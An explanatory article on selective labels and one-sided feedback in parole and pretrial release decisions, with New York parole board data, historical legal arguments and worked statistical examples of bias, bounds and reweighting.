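# Selective labels and one-sided feedback in decisions to detain or release

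## Risk scores, release decisions and what is recorded afterwards

Courts and parole boards decide whether to detain or release people, and many of these decisions depend largely on a forecast of whether the person would commit a crime or miss a court date if released. The forecast can be tested only if the person is released, because nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved in the community. Researchers speak of *selective labels* when the data record outcomes only for the people whom an official chose to release, and of *one-sided feedback* when only one of the two possible decisions reveals the outcome. Criminologists, economists, statisticians and computer scientists all study the subject, mostly with data from the United States.

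### Parole and pretrial release

Parole is supervised release from prison before the full sentence has run. Whether anyone has to make a forecast depends on the type of sentence. Under an indeterminate sentence, a court sets a minimum and a maximum, such as 15 years to life, and after the minimum a board decides when the person may leave, which is called discretionary parole. Under a determinate sentence, the court fixes the term and the board usually has much less to decide. *Chapter 32 Parole* (Kintz, 2025), a guide to New York law for prisoners, separates discretionary parole from the supervised release that a sentencing judge orders in advance. Board decisions cover only some of the people who leave prison. In New York, conditional releases, which do not require a favourable board vote, now outnumber releases on parole, according to *Report says conditional releases pass parole as leading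 release mechanism* (Amsterdam News, 2026).

In a pretrial release decision, a judge determines after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) list the judge's options: release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, and detention. Because the law presumes the defendant innocent, they say judges should reserve detention for those at greatest risk of missing court or committing another crime. A parole candidate, by contrast, has already been convicted and is serving a sentence. The two decisions differ a great deal legally, but the prediction problem is much the same.

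### Scores, thresholds and overrides

A *risk score* is an estimate, from recorded facts about a person, of the chance of a stated failure within a stated time after release. *Failure* means whatever bad outcome the study or tool counts, such as a new arrest, a violent arrest or a missed court date. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write X for the recorded facts (age, charges, criminal history) and Y for the outcome. The score is a function of X. A judge or board member sees X too, but may also notice and use facts that are missing from the data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. These facts are called *unobservables*. Human judgment is also affected by noise, for instance from fatigue or a candidate's demeanour.

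To build a statistical risk score, a developer starts with records of people who were released in the past, including whether each one failed within the chosen period. The developer then finds the weights on the recorded facts that best predict failure. Applying the same weights to a new candidate for release gives a probability of failure. Most tools now in use are fairly simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that older statistical models are far more common in the field than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, a common pretrial tool, uses nine factors, and its weights appear to be logistic regression coefficients rounded to whole numbers.

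The usual measure of how well a risk tool predicts failure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person who failed above a randomly chosen person who did not. Ranking by coin toss would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. Tools in this range rank people better than chance but still put many in the wrong order.

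To turn a probability into a recommendation, someone has to choose a *threshold*, the probability above which a person counts as high risk. Data cannot settle where it should lie. Suppose that releasing a person who then fails does harm R, and that detaining a person who would not have failed does harm M. If the chance of failure is p, the expected harm of release is p × R and the expected harm of detention is (1 − p) × M, so detention does less harm on average when p is greater than M / (M + R). Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad would set the threshold at 50 percent, while someone who thinks a failed release is five times as bad would set it at one in six, or about 17 percent, and would detain many more people on the same evidence. This calculation covers only risk, but it shows why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold a normative matter.

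The simplest rule is to release people whose risk scores fall below a threshold and detain the rest. An *override* is a human decision that departs from this rule's recommendation. Denying release to someone with a low risk score is a *cautious override*, and releasing someone with a high risk score is a *lenient override*.

### The New York State Board of Parole

The governor fills the 19 seats on New York's parole board with the consent of the state senate. Three commissioners normally conduct each interview, but staff shortages have often cut panels to two. Heller, Green and colleagues (2021) reported this in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, a study for the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform organisation.

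New York's parole statute, *Section 259-I* (New York State Senate, 2025), allows release only if there is a "reasonable probability" that the person will live at liberty without violating the law, if release is compatible with the welfare of society, and if it will not "so deprecate the seriousness" of the crime as to undermine respect for law. Only the first condition plainly requires a forecast of the person's conduct. The board must weigh, among other things, the prison record, release plans, statements from victims, the offence and prior convictions. If it refuses release, it must give detailed written reasons within two weeks and set a date for reconsideration no more than 24 months away.

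The board adopted risk tools in stages. The older law provided that the board's guidelines "may consider" a risk and needs instrument, according to an appellate opinion reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack. In 2011 the legislature required written procedures that incorporate risk and needs principles. The board responded by adopting COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial instrument. In *Matter of Kennedy v New York State Bd. of Parole* (2014), a state appeals court (the Appellate Division, Second Department) described the inputs to COMPAS as the prisoner's criminal record, disciplinary history, support network, drug use and readiness for employment, along with a questionnaire that the prisoner completes. COMPAS gives separate ratings for risks such as violence, arrest and absconding (failing to report to a parole officer).

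DCJS, the state agency that keeps arrest records, tested how well the New York version predicts rearrest in its *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*. The AUC for rearrest within two years was 0.71, but the people studied were on probation, and the figure may not hold for people who have spent decades in prison.

There has been dispute over how much the scores bind the board. In *Matter of Linares* (2015), a prisoner's lawyer argued before the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, that commissioners could use COMPAS "in any manner they wish". Under a regulation in force since September 2017, *Parole release decision-making* in the N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs., the scores "shall" guide the board. If the board denies release against the scores, it must name the scale from which it departs and give an individualized reason. The regulation does not impose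 a matching duty on a panel that releases a high scorer. It also sets no threshold, so describing New York denials as overrides means treating a low rating as a recommendation to release. *Senate Bill S1861*, a proposal in the New York State Senate, uses the word "override" and would make the assessment presumptive evidence of risk.

The board made a cautious override in 2022 when it denied release to Yvette Green, who was serving 25 years to life for murder, despite what its decision called "low risk and low need scores". The panel wrote that it departed from the scores particularly on felony violence, arrest and criminal involvement. In *Green v Towns* (2024) the Supreme Court, New York County, which is a trial court, found no adequate individualized reason for the departure. The judge concluded that the board had relied solely on the seriousness of the offence, and ordered a new hearing.

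Heller and colleagues read 168 transcripts of parole interviews that ended in denial, and in 85 percent of them the candidate had a low risk score for violence and arrest. The sample cannot be used to estimate a rate for New York as a whole, because it included only denials and only people serving life sentences. In 60 percent of the cases, the commissioners cited only the original crime. A board that denies release as further punishment is not predicting what the person will do, so later good conduct could not prove it wrong. The term *mistaken denial* therefore applies only when the board detains a person because of risk and that person would not have failed if released.

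The board's willingness to release people has also changed. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) puts the grant rate at just under 20 percent for 2012 to 2015, 31 percent in 2017 and 44 percent in 2018. For October 2025, the Vera Institute of Justice's *Trends in New York Parole Release Rates* shows 296 grants from 662 scheduled interviews, or 45 percent.

### The outcome if released

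Whether a denial is mistaken depends on what the person would have done if released. Y(release) stands for that outcome and equals 1 if the person would fail within the follow-up period and 0 if not. Everyone who comes before the board has a value of Y(release), including those who stay in prison. The value depends on the date and conditions of release, so the same person might have a different one two years later, or with a job to go to. Each person's value is either 1 or 0, whereas a score of 15 percent means that about 15 in 100 people with similar records would fail, if the tool is accurate.

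Two decisions and two possible values make four combinations. The names in brackets are terms from testing. A "positive" is a forecast of failure, and a denial on grounds of risk counts as one.

| | Would fail: Y(release) = 1 | Would not fail: Y(release) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Board releases** | Mistaken release (false negative) | Correct release (true negative) |
| **Board denies** | Correct denial (true positive) | Mistaken denial (false positive) |

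A person's column becomes known over time only if they are released (the upper row). For people who are denied release (the lower row), the ordinary record cannot refute the prediction implied by the denial. A denial does produce records (an interview transcript, written reasons, a date for the next hearing), but they do not show how the person would have behaved outside.

The New York data have this structure. Laqueur and Copus collected the parole board's hearings for 2012 to 2015, in which 4,561 people won parole and commissioners issued 18,794 denials to 16,068 people. Of those who won parole, 393 did not leave prison, perhaps because of a disciplinary matter or a failed housing plan. The study covered only men, and the researchers trained their model on the remaining 4,168. They linked each man to his arrest history through a state identification number and counted arrests over the three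 years after release.

The length of the follow-up is a choice, and it affects what counts as a failure. With a three-year window, a man who isn't arrested until the fourth year is recorded as a success. The DCJS study followed probationers for two years. In pretrial cases, the period of interest ends when the case does, which is often much sooner.

California's published figures have the same gap. CalMatters' *Many California prisoners get a second chance* (2026) reports that fewer than 3 percent of the prisoners paroled there reoffend, and that the share of candidates found suitable for parole fell from 39 percent in 2018 to below 25 percent in 2025. The reoffending rate covers only people whom the commissioners released, and no corresponding rate exists for those they refused.

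### What an arrest measures

Even for people who are released, the record shows arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. Some people are arrested for crimes they did not commit, and some crimes never lead to an arrest because nobody reports them or the police do not find the offender. The New York data that Laqueur and Copus used also include only unsealed arrests for which police take fingerprints, and only those made within the state, so a parolee who commits a burglary in New Jersey may be counted as not having reoffended.

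Researchers count a person as having failed when the chosen event appears in the file. An arrest can appear there in error, because police arrested someone who did nothing or because a clerk entered the arrest under the wrong person. Uneven policing also distorts comparisons, because officers who search more people for drugs record more possession arrests, even among people who behave no differently from those elsewhere. Laqueur and Copus therefore analysed violent felony arrests as well as all arrests, reasoning that police have less discretion over serious violence. This helps with uneven policing but does not account for violent crimes that the police never solve.

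### A board with 1,000 candidates

The later arguments use an invented example. A parole board considers 1,000 candidates, of whom a risk score rates 600 as low risk and 400 as high risk. The board releases 300 of the low scorers and 40 of the high scorers, a release rate of 34 percent, which is close to New York's in 2017. It denies the rest because of risk. Failure means any recorded arrest within three years. Of those released, 45 of the 300 low scorers and 16 of the 40 high scorers fail.

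| Score | Decision | People | Failed | Did not fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Released | 300 | 45 | 255 |
| Low | Denied (cautious override) | 300 | Unknown | Unknown |
| High | Released (lenient override) | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| High | Denied | 360 | Unknown | Unknown |

Each of the 1,000 candidates has a value of Y(release). The board's files contain 340 of them.

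## Why a wrong release comes to light and a wrong denial does not

The invented board's files lack outcomes only for the people it refused to release, so a later check can find mistaken releases but not mistaken denials. American lawyers worked out this argument around 1970, during a political fight over whether judges should be able to jail defendants before trial to prevent crimes.

### The argument

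A board that denies release because of risk predicts that the person would fail if released, or would be too likely to fail. Officials make such predictions in many settings. Shah's *Dangerousness and Mental Illness* lists fifteen types of decision in which officials consider how dangerous someone is, including bail, sentencing, prison furloughs, parole and discharge from a mental hospital. The prediction was explicit in Illinois, where, according to von Hirsch's *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons* (1972), a sociologist at each prison wrote the parole board a statistical report that ended with the percentage of people in the prisoner's class who were likely to violate parole.

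The prediction is tested only if the person is released. Reviewing the outcomes will therefore reveal mistakes among the lenient overrides but never among the cautious ones.

Suppose an auditor asks how the invented board's overrides turned out. Of the 40 high scorers whom the board released, 16 failed, or 40 percent, and the auditor can list them by name. The 300 cautious overrides have no failure rate because those people were not released. If they resembled the low scorers whom the board did release, 15 percent of them would have failed and 255 would not. The board may have picked out the riskier low scorers, but even if those 300 were twice as likely to fail, 210 of the denials would have been mistaken, about 13 times the number of failures on the auditor's list. The files contain no evidence of which assumption is closer to the truth.

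The argument does not prove that boards make many mistaken denials, because even a board with perfect foresight would have no record of how the people it denied would have behaved if released. Any claim about the number of mistaken denials needs other evidence.

### How the argument developed

Courts relied on psychiatrists' predictions when they committed people to mental hospitals. In a 1970 article that von Hirsch quotes, Alan Dershowitz, a law professor at Harvard, reported finding fewer than a dozen studies that had followed up such predictions. Those studies suggested that psychiatrists overpredict antisocial conduct, expecting it from many people who would not have engaged in it. For the further point that detention itself prevents anyone from checking such predictions, von Hirsch cites another Dershowitz essay, *On Preventive Detention*, and a 1970 article by the legal scholar Laurence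 Tribe.

Von Hirsch applied the point to convicted prisoners whom the state holds beyond their punishment because it expects further crimes. He wrote that "any system of preventive incarceration conceals erroneous confinements, while revealing erroneous releases." He expected officials who see only erroneous releases to confine more and more people. He also thought, on statistical grounds, that the concealed errors were numerous, because serious violence is rare.

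To show why rarity matters, he borrowed a model that Albert Rosen of the University of Minnesota had published in 1954. Rosen imagined a test for suicide risk among 12,000 mental patients, of whom 40 would kill themselves. A test that classified 75 percent of each group correctly would identify 30 of the 40, but it would also flag 2,990 of the other 11,960. A much stricter cutoff that cleared 99.5 percent of the patients who were not suicidal would still wrongly flag 60, and Rosen estimated that it would find only one of the 40.

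Von Hirsch cited a study by Wenk and Robison of young offenders in California, 2.4 percent of whom went back into custody for a violent offence within 15 months of release. A psychologist who worked with their data estimated that a formula could identify about half of the violent group, with eight false positives for every correct identification. In a group of 1,000 such offenders, 24 would be violent, and the formula would flag 12 of them along with 96 people who would not be violent. If the authorities detained everyone the formula flagged and released the rest, the 12 violent offenders it missed could come to light over the next 15 months, but the 96 mistaken denials would not.

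The eight-to-one ratio was a projection, and it depends on counting only violence. When Wenk and Robison counted every kind of parole violation, the failure rate rose to 39.9 percent. With a rate that high, a formula would raise far fewer false alarms. Von Hirsch replied that many of those violations were too minor to justify long or indefinite confinement.

Dershowitz (1973), in *Preventive Confinement*, described an experiment in which the psychologist Thorndike had a blindfolded student throw darts at a board and never told him whether he had hit it. The student's aim did not improve with practice. Dershowitz argued that judges do not improve either if they never learn what became of the people they sentenced.

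Dershowitz's example was Judge Campbell, a federal judge with twenty years on the bench. In *United States v. Wiley* (1960), Campbell predicted that Wiley would go back to his criminal friends and that the other defendants had better prospects of rehabilitation. In 1968 the Bureau of Prisons told Dershowitz that Wiley had apparently stayed out of trouble. Police had arrested each of the others at least once since their release, and one, who had been arrested six times, was in prison for burglary.

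One case proves little about judges in general, and the obstacle in *Wiley* was different from the one a parole board faces. The outcomes in *Wiley* existed, and Dershowitz needed only to write a letter to get them. When a parole board denies release, no one observes how the prisoner would have behaved if released.

An experiment by Hakeem, which von Hirsch describes, also casts doubt on whether professional experience improves prediction. Hakeem gave summaries of 200 parolees' cases to ten parole officers and ten people with no correctional background. Half of the parolees had been returned to prison for a violation. The laypeople predicted the outcomes substantially more accurately than the officers did. But parole officers, unlike parole boards, see how the people they supervise turn out, so missing feedback cannot fully explain the officers' worse predictions.

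Goldkamp (1985) applied the argument to bail. In 1978, 23 states and the District of Columbia had laws on the danger a defendant might pose before trial. By 1984, 34 states, the District and the federal government had them. Goldkamp asked whether these laws gave people fair notice. An ordinary criminal statute describes an act, and a person can avoid punishment by not committing it. A judge who detains a defendant as dangerous is responding to a predicted act, and the detained defendant has no chance to show that he would not have committed it. Goldkamp therefore called such dangers "unfalsifiable". Von Hirsch and Dershowitz had mostly been concerned with what officials fail to learn, and Goldkamp also considered the detained person, who cannot prove the officials wrong.

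The word "unfalsifiable" is a little too strong. Philosophers use it for claims that no possible observation could contradict, but releasing a defendant could easily show that a prediction of robbery before trial was wrong. Detention prevents that observation, though sometimes another authority orders a release. Steadman (1980), in *Right Not To Be a False Positive*, pointed out that most of the data on the accuracy of psychiatrists' predictions came from patients whom courts had released against psychiatric advice.

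### What it means for a denial to be wrong

So far, "wrong denial" has meant a mistaken denial. Whether a denial is mistaken depends only on Y(release), regardless of what the board could have known when it decided.

A critic may instead mean that the person's risk was below the threshold for detention. Whether it was depends on the evidence available when the board decided and on where the threshold lies, so one person's later behaviour cannot settle the question. *Danger Ahead*, an article on pretrial risk tools, argues that the moral judgments behind such rules do not currently get appropriate public scrutiny.

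Or the critic may mean that the board should have released the person after weighing risk together with punishment, the interests of victims and anything else the law makes relevant.

The three meanings give different counts for the same decisions. If each of the 300 people in the cautious overrides had a 15 percent risk and the threshold was 30 percent, all 300 denials were wrong by the threshold. About 255 were mistaken denials, and the other 45 were not, because those people would have failed. The table lacks the information needed to calculate how many were wrong all things considered.

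The board also made mistaken denials when it followed the score, which recommended refusing the 360 high scorers it detained. If they would have failed at the same 40 percent rate as the high scorers it released, 216 of them would not have failed. Those 216 denials would be mistaken, even though all 360 were right by a 30 percent threshold. A board that always followed an accurate score would therefore still detain many people who would not have failed.

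Miller and Morris (1987) openly accepted this consequence in *Predictions of Dangerousness*. They took the best long-term predictions of violence to be right about one time in three, and argued that detaining three people to prevent one violent crime could still be justified. Under the threshold formula, it is justified if the crime does at least twice as much harm as a needless detention. With eight false positives for every correct prediction, the crime would have to do at least eight times as much harm.

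Von Hirsch rejected this kind of calculation altogether. He thought a system that officials know will confine harmless people is as unacceptable as one they know will convict innocent people, however large the total benefit. But he was discussing people who had already served their full punishment, while Miller and Morris let predictions influence a sentence only within the range of punishment the offender deserved for the crime. The two positions are therefore closer than they appear.

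Refusing parole under a sentence of 15 years to life is hard to classify as either punishment or prevention. The court has authorised detention for life, so every later refusal may seem to be part of the punishment. But someone who believes that 15 years was punishment enough will regard a refusal on grounds of risk in year 16 as purely preventive, and on that view von Hirsch's objection applies in full.

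### Omitted payoff bias

A low risk score does not by itself show that a denial was wrong, because the board may have had reasons unrelated to risk, such as the seriousness of the crime or the views of victims. Economists call any consequence that matters to a decision-maker a payoff. *Omitted payoff bias* is the error of judging decisions on one payoff, such as avoiding arrests, when the decision-maker also cared about others.

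Leaving out one of the decision-maker's aims is a different problem from unobservables, which are missing facts about risk, such as an unrecorded gang tattoo. For example, a commissioner who thinks that 20 years is too short a term for murder would refuse release even if the risk were zero.

Suppose the invented board had refused 100 of the 300 low scorers as further punishment and only 200 because of risk. At a 15 percent failure rate, 170 of those 200 denials would be mistaken. A researcher who treated all 300 refusals as predictions would report 255 mistaken denials, which is 50 percent too many.

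The same difficulty arises with bail. *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (Yang, 2017) identifies three main objectives in most jurisdictions: to release as many defendants as possible, to prevent flight and to protect the community. A score for missed court dates bears only on flight. A judge might detain a defendant who had threatened a witness, even though he was almost certain to appear. On the flight score alone, that decision would look like an error. Goldkamp found the danger to witnesses explicitly stated in the laws of nine states, the District of Columbia and the federal government. Even a score for new crimes may not match the judge's concern. Some of the laws that Goldkamp surveyed referred to "any felony" and others to serious bodily harm, and a person can be a high risk for one and a low risk for the other.

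Omitted payoffs do not excuse every denial of a low scorer. If a board writes that it refused release because of risk, a critic can fairly judge the refusal as a prediction. But written reasons are imperfect evidence of motive. Miller and Morris complained that predictions of dangerousness sometimes concealed the real basis for psychiatric commitments, which was a belief that the person needed treatment. A parole board could likewise write "risk" when most of its members had punishment in mind, or cite the original crime because they saw it as a sign of what the prisoner might do next. A researcher who compares denials with risk scores has to find out from other evidence what the board was trying to achieve.

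### Hard cases

Many people whom a board refuses are released later, and their outcomes give some evidence about the refusal but do not settle whether it was right. Suppose a board refuses a man in 2022 and releases him in 2024, and he is not arrested by 2027. The board's prediction covered the three years from 2022, and he spent two of them in prison. What he would do if released may also have changed by 2024. An arrest in 2026 would be just as hard to interpret, because the extra time in prison may have made him more likely to offend. Von Hirsch noted that some studies suggest imprisonment has this effect. If the board releases only people it thinks have changed, their outcomes reveal little about those it keeps refusing.

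An escaped prisoner is free despite the board's decision to detain him, so his conduct outside is observable in principle. But escape is itself a crime, so by many definitions he has already failed. He also lives in hiding, without a parole officer or a lawful job. His behaviour as a fugitive is therefore a poor guide to Y(release), which is what he would have done on parole.

Boards often look at conduct in prison, which they can observe for every prisoner. Its value as a substitute for conduct after release depends on how far behaviour carries over from one setting to another. Shah argued, from a review of psychological research, that behaviour depends on how a person and a situation interact. He cited work on mental patients in which adjustment after discharge depended on jobs, family and other support outside, and could not be predicted accurately from behaviour in hospital. Prison also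 removes many opportunities for crime, such as breaking into houses.

Prison conduct still has some value as evidence. Shah also described a study by the social psychologist Hans Toch and J. Douglas Grant of 128 men with histories of repeated violence. Some of these men had consistent ways of dealing with others that led to fights in many different situations. A prisoner who repeatedly attacks people has therefore probably shown something about how he would behave outside. A peaceful prison record is weaker evidence because, as von Hirsch pointed out, confinement can temporarily suppress a person's usual behaviour.

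A wrong release does not come to light if the crime that follows goes undetected. If a third of the high scorers who reoffended were never arrested, there would be 24 failures rather than the 16 recorded, and the true failure rate would be 60 percent. Those who favour detention can therefore fairly reply that the record can make releases look safer than they were. Miller and Morris thought that violence went unrecorded less often than property crime, and they refused to let guesses about unreported crime strengthen the case for relying on predictions. The asymmetry remains, because the police may discover a crime by someone on parole but cannot discover that a person in prison would have committed none.

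The last difficulty is that testing a probability takes many outcomes, whereas a single outcome can refute a flat prediction, such as Judge Campbell's claim that Wiley would return to crime. Suppose that the board releases a woman whose risk is 30 percent, and she stays out of trouble for three years. Her success does not show that the score was wrong, since about 70 in every 100 people like her would do the same. If the board's threshold was 17 percent, her success does not show that it was right to release her either. If all 40 lenient overrides had carried a 30 percent risk, the expected number of failures would be 12, with a standard deviation of about 2.9, so chance could easily explain the 16 that occurred.

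For the same reason, a release that ends badly may have been the right decision. The board released 300 low scorers, and 45 of them failed. If each had a 15 percent risk and the threshold was 17 percent, the board was right by that standard to release all 300. The 45 failures are still recorded as mistaken releases, and a newspaper can report any one of them without mentioning the 255 who did not fail.

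## The selective labels problem

The estimate of 255 mistaken denials among the invented board's low scorers is too high if the board chose the riskier people in that group to deny. The size of the overestimate depends on what the board knew that wasn't in the file.

### The formal definition

The formal definition uses four symbols. X stands for the recorded facts about a person, Z for the unobservables, D for the decision (1 for release, 0 for denial), and Y(release) for the outcome if released. The files contain X and D for everyone, Y(release) only where D = 1, and Z for no one. Machine-learning researchers call a recorded outcome a *label* when they use it to train or test a model, hence the name selective labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as an example.

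A model trained on such files estimates P(Y(release) = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of failure for a person with these recorded facts whom an official chose to release. A board deciding a new case needs P(Y(release) = 1 | X), the chance for anyone with these recorded facts. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) drew this distinction in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, and most of the difficulties below follow from it.

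In pretrial records, missing outcomes can look like successes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examines 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. Where the judge had denied bail, the files showed a failure to appear in only 0.01 percent of cases, because jailed defendants come to court in custody. A model trained on those uncorrected entries would treat the defendants whom judges trusted least as the most reliable. Steging and Zbiegień also treated the outcome as missing when a defendant did not pay the bail a judge had set, since that defendant usually stayed in jail. People who cannot pay make up about a third of the pretrial detention population in the United States, so the release variable D has to record whether the defendant went free, whatever the judge ordered.

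### An example with hidden risk

In a hypothetical example, a parole board reviews 1,000 prisoners whose files are identical, so any risk score must rate them alike. Half have a 10 percent chance of failing if released, and the other half have a 50 percent chance. The difference comes from something commissioners notice at the interview but nobody writes down, such as whether a prisoner has broken with his old associates. The board releases 400 of the safer prisoners and 100 of the riskier ones.

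| Hidden risk | People | Released | Failed | Denied | Would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 50 | 400 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 90 (18%) | 500 | 210 (42%) |

The released prisoners fail at a rate of 18 percent, and the denied prisoners would have failed at 42 percent. Since the board denied exactly half, the true average is midway between the two, at 30 percent. For people with the same X, the general rule is:

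average risk = (share released × failure rate of the released) + (share denied × failure rate the denied would have had)

The files supply every term except the last failure rate.

A model trained on the released prisoners would give all 1,000 a risk of 18 percent. Files on a million such prisoners would make the estimate more precise but leave it at 18 percent. Developers usually test a model on cases they have set aside, but here those cases would also be released prisoners, who fail at 18 percent, so the model would pass. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says the core problem of the field is that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

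If the board relied on the 18 percent figure and released everyone, it would expect 180 failures and get 300. An auditor who relied on it would conclude that 410 of the 500 denials were mistaken, when the true number is 290. The board would also look arbitrary, because it released only half of a group of people whose records are the same. But its choices led to 90 failures, while releasing 500 people by lottery would have led to about 150.

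The bias vanishes if the board reacts to something unrelated to risk. Suppose commissioners favour prisoners with a firm handshake, which is equally common in both groups and unrelated to later behaviour. The board then releases 250 prisoners from each group. Of these 500, 25 + 125 = 150 fail, or 30 percent, and the denied prisoners would have failed at the same rate. The model's estimate is now correct, even though the files still omit the reason for the board's choices.

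A formula covers both versions. Among people with identical files:

failure rate of the released − average risk = Cov(risk, chance of release) / average chance of release

The covariance (Cov) is negative when riskier people are less likely to be released, and zero when risk and the chance of release are unrelated. In the first version, the safer prisoners had an 80 percent chance of release and the riskier ones had a 20 percent chance. The covariance is −0.06, and dividing by 0.5 gives a bias of −12 percentage points. With the handshake, both are zero. A board with consistently bad judgment might release 100 of the safer prisoners and 400 of the riskier ones. Of those released, 42 percent would then fail, and a model trained on them would overstate the average risk. So a researcher cannot tell even the direction of the bias without knowing whether the officials' unrecorded impressions are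 any good.

### What the data show without assumptions

Without assuming anything about the denied prisoners, a researcher can still calculate the lowest and highest possible failure rates. If none of the 500 would have failed, there would be 90 failures among the 1,000, or 9 percent. If all of them would have failed, there would be 590, or 59 percent. The true rate could be anywhere in between. This is called partial identification, meaning that the data limit a quantity to a range but do not determine its value. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) follows the economist Charles Manski's 1989 work in starting from the assumption that, for each kind of file, the failure rate among the unseen cases may be anything from 0 to 1.

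The width of the range equals the share of people denied, which is 50 percentage points here. When a board releases just under 20 percent of candidates, as New York's did from 2012 to 2015, the range is about 80 points wide.

The possible failure rates for the invented board's two score groups overlap so much that they do not show which group is riskier. The rate for low scorers lies between 7.5 percent (45 of 600) and 57.5 percent (345 of 600), and the rate for high scorers between 4 percent (16 of 400) and 94 percent (376 of 400). Few people would believe that high scorers are safer, but the reason for rejecting that idea has to come from outside these files.

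Even ranges this wide can sometimes show that one rule makes fewer errors than another. Suppose a rule predicts that all 200 defendants with a certain kind of record will fail, and judges had released 180 of them, of whom 18 failed. Even if the other 20 would all have failed, which is the best case for the rule, it is wrong about 162 people. A rival rule that predicts none of the 200 will fail is wrong about 38 at most, so it makes fewer errors whatever the 20 would have done. Liu, Molinari and Velez also fill in every missing outcome in favour of the existing rule. They use this method to look for a rival that is more accurate for each of two groups without widening the gap between the shares of each group that it flags.

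The device is much less useful for parole. Suppose a rule labels all 400 of the invented board's high scorers as failures, and a rival labels them all as successes. If the 360 denied people would all have failed, the rule is wrong 24 times and the rival 376 times. If none of them would have failed, the rule is wrong 384 times and the rival 16 times. Choosing between them would require observing more outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) proposes ranking unseen cases by how much ambiguity each would remove relative to its cost.

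### Missing at random and overlap

To get a single number, a researcher has to assume something about the people the board denied. The usual assumption, called *missing at random*, is that among people with the same X, the denied would have failed at the same rate as the released. The name is misleading, because the assumption allows the board to favour low scorers as heavily as it likes. It fails when the board also selects on unobservables related to the outcome, such as whether someone has dropped his old associates. A board that reacts to handshakes still satisfies it, because handshakes are unrelated to the outcome.

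The missing-at-random assumption is usually paired with *overlap*, the requirement that every kind of person in the data has some chance of release. Strict overlap requires that this chance never fall below some fixed positive number. When missing at random and strict overlap both hold, the data determine the answer.

The standard method is then to reweight the released people to represent all candidates. The invented board released half of the low scorers, so each released low scorer counts as two people. It released a tenth of the high scorers, so each of those counts as ten. Among those released, 45 low scorers and 16 high scorers failed, so the estimate for all 1,000 candidates is (45 × 2) + (16 × 10) = 250 failures, or 25 percent. The unweighted rate among the released is lower, at 18 percent, because the board released few high scorers.

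Andrews and Oster (2017), in *Weighting for External Validity*, call reweighting the well-known solution when a sample and a population differ only in observed variables, but add that the two often differ in unobserved variables too. This is probably true of release decisions, since judges are likely to rely on private information that the recorded facts do not fully capture, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) argues. Reweighting on the recorded facts does not correct for differences in that private information. In the example with hidden risk, all 500 released prisoners have the same file and the same weight of two, so the reweighted failure rate is still 18 percent.

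Steging and Zbiegień tested how the handling of detained defendants affects predictions of missed court dates. They trained three types of model and handled the detained in five ways. They counted them all as appearing, as the data recorded them, counted them all as failing to appear, dropped them, dropped them and reweighted the released defendants, or gave each one an outcome based on the most similar released defendants. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. Reweighting produced almost the same predictions as dropping the detained without reweighting. People with the same recorded facts get the same weight, so reweighting cannot change the failure rate within such a group, which is what a flexible model estimates. The similar predictions are therefore not evidence that the outcomes were missing at random. Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the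 first two methods as lower and upper bounds.

Reweighting also fails when nobody in a group is released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release. The weight is one divided by the chance of release, so if that chance is zero, the weight is undefined and there is nobody to apply it to. Estimates are also unreliable when the chance is close to zero. If a court releases only one of 200 such defendants, that person stands in for all 200, and the estimated failure rate is either 0 or 100 percent. A model will still produce a score for the group by extrapolating from other defendants, but nobody can check it.

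Researchers can look for gaps in overlap by counting how often officials released each kind of person. They can't check missing at random this way, because the comparison would require the missing outcomes. The two assumptions also conflict. Adding recorded facts to X makes missing at random easier to believe, since it leaves fewer relevant facts in Z, but it also divides people into smaller groups, more of which contain no one who was released. If the files held everything the board considered, and the board always treated identical cases alike, it would release everyone in some groups and no one in the rest.

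When a board releases one of two people with identical files and denies the other, something outside the files made the difference. Reweighting gives the right answer only if that factor was unrelated to risk, as a handshake or the chance assignment of a case to a strict or lenient judge would be. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the variation between strict and lenient judges in a method called contraction.

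### Similar problems in other fields

In the 1970s, economists met a version of the problem when they studied women's wages. The data showed a wage only for women who had jobs, and women who could earn more were more likely to take one. James Heckman's solution uses two equations. In the first, an outcome appears in the data (D = 1) when Wγ + u is greater than zero, where W stands for recorded facts that affect selection, γ for their weights and u for unrecorded influences. In the second, the outcome is Y = Xβ + e, where β holds the weights on the recorded facts X and e stands for unrecorded influences on the outcome. If u and e follow a joint normal distribution, with u scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the average outcome among the people in the data is

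Xβ + ρσλ(Wγ)

Here ρ is the correlation between u and e, σ is the standard deviation of e, and λ is a known function. The second term is the selection bias, which a researcher can estimate and remove. For parole, u would represent a prisoner's unrecorded qualities that appeal to the board, and e would be his unrecorded risk. If the board could perceive that risk and favored safer prisoners, ρ would be negative. If the unrecorded qualities that swayed the board were unrelated to risk, such as a good handshake, ρ would be zero.

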